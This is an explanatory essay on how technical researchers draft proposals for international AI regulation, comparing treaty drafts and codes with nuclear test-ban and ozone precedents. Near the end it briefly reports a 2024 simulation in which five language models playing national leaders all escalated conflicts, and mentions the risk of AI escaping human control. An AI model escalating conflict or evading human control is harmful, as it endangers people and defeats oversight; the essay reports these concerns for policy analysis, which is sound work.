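# How technical researchers write proposals for international AI regulation, and what makes those proposals effective

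## Who writes these proposals, and what does technical knowledge add?

International AI regulation consists of the treaties, codes and standards that govern how companies and governments in more than one country build and use AI systems. Diplomats and lawyers traditionally write such texts, but people trained in computer science, hardware and security have begun to write them too, sometimes before any government has asked them to.

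In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the articles of a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards AI far more capable than people until developers can build it safely. No government had commissioned the text, though according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's introduction to an earlier version, members of both houses of the US Congress had asked what legislation might help.

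In the same introduction, the team writes, "We are not policy experts", and their biographies support this. MIRI describes Aaron Scher as a psychology graduate who went on to research AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), David Abecassis as the former lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics, and Peter Barnett as a physicist with publications in quantum optics. Before this team's proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, with the remark that few people had attempted anything so concrete.

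### The basic terms

A modern AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, which can run to trillions. Training automatically sets these weights by passing huge quantities of data through the model and adjusting them. Engineers don't write the resulting behaviour by hand. Inference means running the finished model, as happens whenever someone asks a chatbot a question. A government might want to stop the training of stronger systems while leaving people free to use existing ones, but this is difficult because the same chips can do both training and inference.

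Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A small cluster of chips can reach the same total as a large one if it runs for longer. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10²⁵ FLOP is ten times 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

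A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the MIRI draft would ban new training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

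Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many AI companies have made building it their goal.

Legal vocabulary matters just as much, since the same sentence has very different effects in different kinds of document. Under international law, a treaty binds the states that join it. A voluntary code binds nobody by itself, but it may accompany a law that does, as the EU's code for general-purpose AI accompanies the AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that companies that sign the code can show they meet their duties under the Act by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign still have those duties and must prove compliance by other means.

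A technical standard is an even more detailed specification that engineers can build to and auditors can check against. It usually comes from a standards organisation such as ISO or the European bodies CEN and CENELEC. Standards gain legal force when a law refers to them, as most AI laws do.

### Five ways into the drafting room

Scher's treaty draft was unsolicited. Someone writing such a draft can include whatever seems necessary, but nobody is obliged to read it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), given some months before the draft was published, Scher described the ideal treaty as one that prevents the danger, lets countries check on each other and costs little, and conceded that the draft would fall short of that in places.

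When a public authority appoints an expert to draft rules, the expert has less freedom but a much better chance of seeing the rules take effect. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, was one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which lists her as a vice-chair. The experts had to work within an act that the EU had already passed, and more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties sent them comments.

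Members of a scientific assessment panel judge the evidence and leave the rules to others. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-chairs the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, which is meant to separate their findings from their governments' positions. Bengio also chaired one of the working groups on the EU code, so the same person can both assess evidence and help write rules.

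Researchers who advise policymakers privately are harder to observe. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie moved from technical safety work into policy and co-founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety. By Segerie's estimate, 70% of the centre's work is invisible from outside because it consists of memos and letters to individual policymakers. One reader who works in the same French circles objected that mistakes in this sort of work go uncorrected, because nobody can criticise a memo they never see. A poor memo may also damage an official's trust in everyone else who works on the subject.

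Finally, technical civil servants apply the rules from inside the regulator. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to prove that automated systems behave as specified, became Lead Scientific Adviser to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes the job as supporting the scientific assessment of those models, along with testing and evaluation.

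### Duties without tools

The most systematic case for involving technical researchers predates the EU code. In *Position*, a 2024 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Reuel, Soder and colleagues examined the AI Act, two US documents and two Chinese regulations. They identified the requirements that depend on technology and compared each with the state of research on data, compute, models and outputs. They repeatedly found that the requirements relied on tools that researchers had not developed or could not make reliable.

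The AI Act, for example, obliges a company to notify the Commission when the computation used to train a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, placed a comparable duty on American developers. An honest company could comply with either rule, but a regulator had no method for finding out whether a dishonest one was training a large model. The remedy that Reuel and colleagues mention, chips that limit or report their own calculations, was still a proposal.

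That gap remained at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips, because the tamper-resistant devices they would prefer still need development. In the talk, Scher also acknowledged that benign AI activity is hard to tell from dangerous activity.

Evaluation is a more encouraging case. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to test them for serious risks using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. In 2024, no such tests existed for many of those risks, and researchers were unsure what the available tests measured. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body with about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, has since done much of this work. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, May 2026) reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading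 model it has tested. One of its tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours.

Still, the institute has no regulatory power and learns nothing from the companies about how they train their best models. It also needs permission to test them. In October 2026 a British minister confirmed that it was evaluating the latest systems under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The confirmation came a month after reports that the White House had asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers. Under any access agreement, a test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but if it finds none, the test may just have been too weak.

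The third example is the theft of model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report how they protected their weights. Reuel and colleagues noted that weights had already leaked, and that ideas such as self-destructing models were far from ready for use. One response is SL5, a security standard for data centres that have to withstand attack by a foreign state. Lisa Thiergart, who founded MIRI's governance team, led the work on it with more than 100 security specialists. *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, gives 2028 as the target for secure facilities. The team has a specification and is building mock data centres, but there is no working example yet.

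### People as well as tools

Reuel and colleagues make a similar argument about staff. They cite a 2017 survey of US graduates in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhD graduates went into government and more than 65% went into companies. To illustrate the consequences, they describe how engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The software escaped closer scrutiny because it was mistakenly labeled low-risk.

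Governments have since hired technical staff, but slowly. The AI Office advertised Abate's post in late 2024. It was still vacant the following May, despite dozens of applications (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*), and in December (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The Commission has now appointed 60 independent experts to advise on enforcement, and *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (European Commission, 2026) announces about 40 more posts for 2027 if the budget allows.

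Pay is part of the problem. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of them have turned down far larger sums from AI companies. Some consider the work worth the lower pay. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving says he left industry for the institute in 2024 because technical work close to policy was even shorter of people than the rest of AI safety.

The survey shows that lawmakers imposed duties nobody could reliably carry out or check. It can't show that researchers would have written better laws, because there was no body of researcher-written law to compare. A legislature may also impose a duty before the tools to meet it exist, to give companies a reason to develop them. Reuel and colleagues themselves reject the idea that technology alone can settle questions of value, and they warn that standards bodies rely on experts from the regulated industry, which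 has a financial stake in the result.

A technically trained author is better placed to see what an inspector would have to measure, and to notice when a threshold in a law no longer serves its purpose. In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the EU code's safety chapter warned of this problem in a statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted their text for about 5 to 15 frontier companies, but said that hundreds of models might exceed 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and that the threshold would then no longer identify the most advanced ones.

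### Sufficiency and uptake

Technical skill mainly affects a proposal's sufficiency, which is whether it would achieve its stated aim if governments adopted and enforced it. It has less effect on uptake, which is any traceable use of the proposal by a government or international body, from borrowed wording to binding law.

Scher and colleagues believe the MIRI draft would have been "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if governments had implemented it when it was written, though they acknowledge that the political will was missing. Their claim is a serious one, but no government has adopted the draft. MIRI replies that political will often appears abruptly, for instance after an alarming near miss. That may be so, but the draft becomes less adequate the longer governments wait. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same amount of compute,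 so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP restricts them less each year.

Segerie's work is the opposite case. The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began, has a reporting framework in which AI companies publicly answer a list of questions. CeSIA helped add questions on whistleblower protection and on the thresholds at which a model's risks become unreasonable. An international body adopted the wording, but the questions are plainly insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, since a company can answer all of them and carry on as before.

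Whether a proposal is sufficient depends largely on its stated aim. The same questions might well be enough if the aim were only to make companies disclose more, and an author can always make a proposal look sufficient by choosing a less ambitious aim. Uptake can also be a misleading measure. Segerie counts how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, and reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI, who argues that officials mostly cite language that was already politically acceptable, so a high count may reflect a change in opinion that somebody else brought about.

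## What did scientists achieve when they drafted earlier international controls?

Scientists have helped governments write controls on dangerous technology since 1946, long enough for us to judge the results. Of the four cases here, three concern nuclear weapons and one concerns chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments used some of the experts' work in every case, but how much this reduced the danger varied widely.

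### An owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, US Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to develop an American policy on atomic energy. According to Atomic Archive's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson realised the committee needed help from people with the time and skills for so large a subject. Five consultants provided that help. Their leader was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The leading physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three came from industry.

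*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* didn't have to argue for international control of atomic energy, because the United States had already committed itself to seeking it, but finding a scheme that would work was hard.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed transferring dangerous nuclear activities from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. It rejected the more obvious system, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons, so an inspector would have to judge what its owners intended. Under the proposal, the authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, keep surveying the world for new ones, and run the most dangerous plants, leaving safer work to national programmes. An inspector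 who found a uranium mine outside the authority's control could then report a violation without knowing what the uranium was for.

The plan had a technical weakness and a political one. The technical weakness was that its line between safe and dangerous work depended partly on "denaturing", which means mixing nuclear fuel with material that makes it harder to use in a bomb. Twelve days after the report came out, a US State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that leading Manhattan Project scientists had met to consider how much safety denaturing provided.

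The plan's political weakness was its transition period. Only the United States had the bomb, and the consultants acknowledged that their plan would end this monopoly sooner. But the handover would take years, during which other countries would have to give up control of their uranium while the Americans still had their weapons.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority and added punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days by proposing the opposite sequence, in which states would first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then agree on controls. The Soviet Union blocked the Baruch Plan. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the two governments were still arguing about the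 sequence in 1957.

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's additions, because the original version also left the United States with the only atomic weapons for years. Some people blame the additions for the failure, and they can't have helped. The original version came closer to being sufficient than any nuclear agreement states have adopted since, but only the United States took it up, as a negotiating position.

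### The 1958 Conference of Experts

By 1957 the American and Soviet governments both wanted something more manageable, and a ban on nuclear tests looked promising. Fallout from tests in the atmosphere was alarming the public, and a state can't easily develop new weapons without testing them. President Eisenhower wanted diplomats to meet only after scientists had worked out how to detect violations. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a test ban was a political question, but then agreed to let the scientists go first.

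The Americans and the Soviets understood the exercise differently from the start. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty was coming and the scientists would settle the details. The Americans meant that the scientists would find out whether a treaty was feasible.

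Experts from eight countries met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground tests were much harder, because explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves. The experts accepted one way to tell them apart, based on whether the ground at distant stations first moves up or down. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations. Detecting that first movement in a weak signal requires many good stations, and the experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

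The number of stations they needed depended on the smallest explosion they wanted to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which would identify 90% of events at five kilotons. The conference recommended a network based on Penney's proposal. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining suspicious events, perhaps 20 to 100 a year. The experts left open whether these inspections would be automatic or whether a country could veto them.

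Diplomatic negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. That month, the United States was carrying out a new series of underground tests, Hardtack II. In January its negotiators announced that the recommended network would be reliable only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. In the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had chaired the American delegation, describes the new data as considerably more reliable than the Rainier data. The Rainier data were not very reliable, though, and only two of the Hardtack explosions had produced seismic data good enough to evaluate the network.

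Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, also developed a new theory of how to cheat. They calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavern could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

Scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain met again in late 1959 to resolve all this, and failed. Barth read the transcripts and found disagreement about instruments, theory and statistics. The most consequential dispute concerned the relation between an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, and its seismic magnitude M:

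- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

At 20 kilotons these formulas differ by only about 0.1. At one kiloton, where log Y is zero, they differ by 0.55. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this difference led to very different estimates of how many earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000.

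The results differed partly because the two sides chose different data. The Soviet scientists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, while the Americans used every station. Both sides had serious arguments, but every scientist's position matched his nationality. Hans Bethe, who supported a test ban, presented the cavern theory with Albert Latter, who opposed one. Barth found no evidence in the records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had instructed the Americans to disagree.

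Later evidence supported the optimists. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew the true number was close to zero. They also write that monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963 by the end of that decade, although nobody built the Geneva network.

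By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory and Khrushchev was offering two or three. They gave up on a complete ban and settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions, because each side assumed that its own instruments would suffice. The treaty was a public health success because it greatly reduced fallout, but it did much less for arms control. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

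The experts could estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but whether a government could accept that number was a political question. Richards and Zavales criticise an earlier American panel for the same confusion of technical and political questions, because it judged the political merits of a ban with no diplomats or political scientists among its members. The episode did lead the US Defense Department to increase funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, which helped to produce the science that the 1958 experts had lacked.

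### Rehearsals for a test ban

After another meeting of experts in Geneva in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never lead to anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a lecture by an Italian seismologist who was there. The disarmament conference in Geneva created such a group, the Group of Scientific Experts, in July 1976, with members from both sides of the Cold War and from neutral countries.

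The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts had a narrow mandate to specify a global network of seismic stations, a way of sending their data and the centres that would process it. Governments didn't ask it whether a test ban was desirable or how many missed explosions would be tolerable. Its first report, in 1978, described a network of more than 50 stations. Each would routinely send a short summary of every signal it detected, and the full recording only on request. The group's members kept agreeing even when relations between the superpowers were poor. Its *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* went to governments in 1984 with every member's support.

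The group then tested its design. In the first trial, in late 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries exchanged basic readings over the world weather services' telecommunications system. The trial showed that the stations needed better equipment and common standards. In the second trial, in 1991, stations also exchanged full recordings, and four data centres analysed them. This convinced the group that a real system should have only one centre. The third trial, with a single centre, started in 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

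Much of this comes from *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismological institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there. Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, so this is an insider's account. The three write proudly, but they are frank about how much depended on politics. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet delegation preferred to move in small steps, and its experts had stayed away from workshops outside Geneva for years. Both changed under Mikhail Gorbachev.

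In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project aimed to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The first year would cost NRDC an estimated $2.4 million. By late summer, its scientists were operating seismometers around the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, after governments had failed for almost three decades to agree on stations there.

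The project was less private on the Soviet side. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986) reported that the Americans were due to leave for Kazakhstan on 8 July. On 9 July, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally endorsed the work in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986) and instructed its propaganda department to publicise it in *Pravda* and on television. The US government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of the measuring device it preferred.

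NRDC says the project helped persuade the House of Representatives to vote in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, though NRDC isn't the best judge of its own influence. Congress dropped the measure in October. NRDC's seismologists had no part in designing a global system, but they showed that the Soviet government would accept American instruments beside its test site, which no official panel had been able to establish.

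Negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests started in 1994, after the Cold War had ended and several nuclear powers had stopped testing. Governments agreed in advance to take the group's work into account. Most of the 50 primary seismic stations in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came from the third trial, and the group also proposed the auxiliary seismic network, which has 120 stations. The full design has 321 stations, including some that detect sound in the air and oceans and others that sample the air for radioactive particles.

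The negotiators also avoided the problem of 1959 by letting member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty's data centre analyses signals and sends the results to every member state.

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them had not done so in 2021, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organisation in Vienna is still preparing for entry into force (CTBTO Youth Group, 2026), and until then nobody can demand an on-site inspection. But the monitoring network already works, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

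### Regular revision under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on production. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Diplomats in Montreal agreed to halve CFC consumption before the end of the century, although scientists hadn't yet established that CFCs caused the Antarctic loss.

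Cutting by half was not enough to stop chlorine from building up. But the diplomats had also written Article 6, which requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. There are now three standing panels, on atmospheric science, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel's committees, which include engineers from companies that use the chemicals, report on which uses have a workable substitute, how soon it could be available and what it would cost.

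Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol allows the parties to speed up the reductions for a chemical already on the list. They try for consensus, and if that fails, a two-thirds majority can bind every party without a new round of ratification. They soon used this procedure, agreeing in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000 and in 1992 to move the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol, and in its 2022 assessment the scientific panel expected ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level around 2066.

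The panels had favourable conditions. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the replacements, and it announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Countries that stayed outside the protocol faced trade restrictions, and poorer countries that joined received money for new equipment. Independent monitoring could also detect cheating. In 2018 American government scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. Researchers later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

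### The theory of epistemic communities

The best-known explanation of such successes is the political scientist Peter Haas's account of epistemic communities, in his 1992 introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise. Its members share values, agree on what causes the problem and how to test claims about it, and want their knowledge to serve the same policy aims.

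Haas argues that when a problem is new and technical, leaders may not know what their own country's interests are, so they ask experts. The experts then define the problem and narrow the range of responses. Some take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their influence lasts longer than any single consultation. If members of the same expert community advise several governments, those governments should arrive at similar policies. The theory therefore works only if leaders are uncertain and the experts agree and have access to decision-makers. Haas applied it to ozone, where scientists and sympathetic officials worked together across several governments and the UN's environment programme.

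Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, in the same issue, describes a community that began in one country. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists developed the idea that enemies could cooperate to make war between them less likely. The US government adopted the idea, and Soviet officials gradually accepted it through meetings between scientists and through negotiation. Adler considers the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles a result.

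Critics object that governments pick the experts who suit them, in which case the advice only justifies decisions that leaders have already made. Adler partly concedes this, arguing that politicians choose among competing ideas for political reasons. For example, Barth describes the three members of the American delegation of 1958 as an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, chosen to match the divisions in Washington. Karen Litfin raises a different difficulty in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), arguing that intermediaries who interpreted the science for officials had more influence than one would expect if scientists simply informed governments.

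The 1959 meeting is even harder for the theory to explain. The scientists had similar training, worked from the same seismograms, and cited the same two authorities on how to measure magnitude, but they still divided by nationality. A defender of Haas could fairly reply that they didn't meet his definition of an epistemic community, because they didn't want the same policy. But that reading makes the theory difficult to test, because we could recognise a community only after its members had agreed.

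The objection that governments only want experts to support positions they already hold is weaker in the ozone case, because Britain changed its position. It resisted deep cuts in CFCs in 1987, then hosted a conference in 1989 to promote such cuts, after the evidence against the chemicals had become much stronger. But substitutes were also getting closer to market in those years, so the change can't be credited to the science alone.

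### What the successes have in common

The test-ban network and the ozone panels went further than the other efforts. Their most visible similarity is that both relied on standing bodies that governments had created and continued to consult, whereas the 1958 conference lasted seven weeks. But sustained work doesn't guarantee agreement, and states have discussed how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention for decades without agreeing on a system. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) say this is because many governments and companies are involved, research skills have spread worldwide, and most biological research has both peaceful and military uses.

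Both successes also concerned something that outsiders could measure, since seismic waves cross borders and CFCs mix into the air everywhere. Outsiders could measure seismic waves in 1958 too, but the experts had by then measured only one underground explosion. The later group spent years practising on ordinary earthquakes before any government's position on a treaty depended on the results.

That timing also affects how governments receive corrections. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists in 1959, treated the 1958 report as binding and the new American data as an attempt to escape it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed in advance that the figures would change, so new assessments were routine.

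Dividing the work between experts and governments doesn't always keep politics out of the technical findings. The ozone panels report and the parties vote, and the test-ban data centre leaves the final judgment to states. US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles promised the same division in 1958, when he said that the scientists would treat detection as a purely technical matter and wouldn't need political guidance. But his government had made any treaty conditional on their findings, so each technical estimate had political consequences.

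Political opportunity clearly mattered too. The Group of Scientific Experts couldn't create it, and had to wait 18 years for negotiations to begin. But political will wasn't enough by itself. According to Richards and Zavales, Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan all apparently favoured a complete ban. They didn't get one, partly because the seismology wasn't ready. When the opportunity returned in 1994, negotiators could start from a system that scientists had already tested.

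### How AI differs

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, rely mainly on the nuclear comparison but also describe its limits. Some of these come from an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who point out that governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are building AI. Those companies may put beating their competitors ahead of national interests. The ozone case shows that governments can restrain private producers, but DuPont had another product to sell. It's harder to see what an AI company would sell instead if a treaty stopped it from building more capable models.

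Nuclear weapons also differ from AI physically. They need scarce materials and large facilities, which is why the consultants of 1946 could consider controlling them at the mine. AI is software, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy it. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned missile or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz know of no comparable measurement that would show whether a model will behave dangerously. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, and they suggest studying whether limits on it would reduce the risks of military AI.

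AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. The trials of the seismic network lasted for years, but the physics of earthquakes stayed the same. By the time a similar programme for AI finished testing its methods, developers might have replaced the systems it tested them on.

Finally, some of the danger from AI is still a forecast. Oppenheimer's colleagues wrote after Hiroshima, and the diplomats in Montreal knew about the ozone hole over Antarctica. Fujimoto and Benz describe the risks of military AI as problems that nobody has completely understood or formally defined. Much of their evidence comes from simulations, such as a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders and all five escalated conflicts. Such results are a reason for concern, but they give treaty writers little basis for choosing a threshold.

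They accept that it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and recommend a more modest Cold War practice, in which rivals exchange information to reduce mistrust without yet agreeing to any limits. In the seismic trials, countries similarly exchanged earthquake recordings for years before any of them had to promise to stop nuclear testing.

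## What kinds of international rules have technical researchers proposed?

Fujimoto and Benz would start with exchanging information and leave limits until later. Most of the technical researchers who have drafted international rules since 2023 want limits now, but they disagree about whether governments should limit the computing power that goes into a model, the chips that supply that power, or what the finished model does. That choice determines what inspectors have to look for and what the United States and China would have to give up.

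### A cap on training compute

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, a draft moratorium from 2023, has the simplest design. States would prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, including military ones. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could proceed if they showed that they were following rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits.

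A single H100 chip could reach the lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, in a month. This assumes the chip runs at 40% of its maximum rate, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A thousand chips would reach the threshold for full prohibition in the same time.

To help enforce the rules, each state would report the size and location of its large concentrations of advanced chips and negotiate terms for independent evaluators to investigate on its territory. It would also rehearse an emergency plan for stopping a training run that was about to cross the upper threshold or had just crossed it. A conference in Geneva would review that threshold at least once a year. A new international agency would adjust both thresholds, and could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

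Parts of the draft are careless. It defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers do most training arithmetic at 16 bits or fewer, so on a literal reading most frontier training wouldn't count. It bans the possession and use of systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have outlawed GPT-4 when it was already on the market. The MIRI draft uses the same figure but applies it to new training. States would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after a second state ratified it, so two small countries could bring it into force without affecting any frontier developer.

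More fundamentally, compute may stop being a good measure of danger. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines laws that assume capability grows with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. "Reasoning" models had already improved without a matching increase in pretraining. If that continues, the laws will lose their effect just as new methods make AI riskier. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes the related shift towards using more compute to run models.

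The drafters anticipated part of this. They called the thresholds imperfect proxies and expected them to need revising as methods improve. They also left states free to add other criteria, such as benchmark scores or particular dangerous capabilities. But lower thresholds are harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines how states could enforce such agreements. Its accompanying summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small for anyone to regulate. If so, states can keep lowering a cap to match improving methods only for a limited time.

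### Audits that can stop development

A cap prohibits every model above a certain size, whatever the model can do. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Rebecca Scholefield and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, and the independent researcher Samuel Martin propose using the threshold to trigger audits instead. Under their Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a developer that crosses it would have to stop only if the auditors found the risk unacceptable.

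The audits would cover the model, the company's information security and its governance. All three matter, because a thief could steal a well-behaved model from a badly protected company, and a company with good security could still ignore its own test results. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have the authority to pause development. Ideally, the treaty would apply to public and private projects, both military and civilian.

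Scholefield and colleagues based this design on a review of proposals published since 2023. They compared how the proposals set risk thresholds, which regulations and type of agreement they called for, and how they handled supporting work such as auditing, verification and incentives to join. They wanted measures that governments could implement immediately, within a structure that could change as research progressed. Their treaty addresses loss of control but not other dangers they consider important, including mass unemployment and extreme inequality.

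Much depends on what counts as "unacceptable". Scholefield and colleagues point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. Engineers can estimate that probability from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. Nobody has comparable data for estimating the chance that an AI system escapes human control, so the institutes would have to rely on judgment and on tests that may miss a dangerous ability. The institutes would also need legal powers that Britain's lacks.

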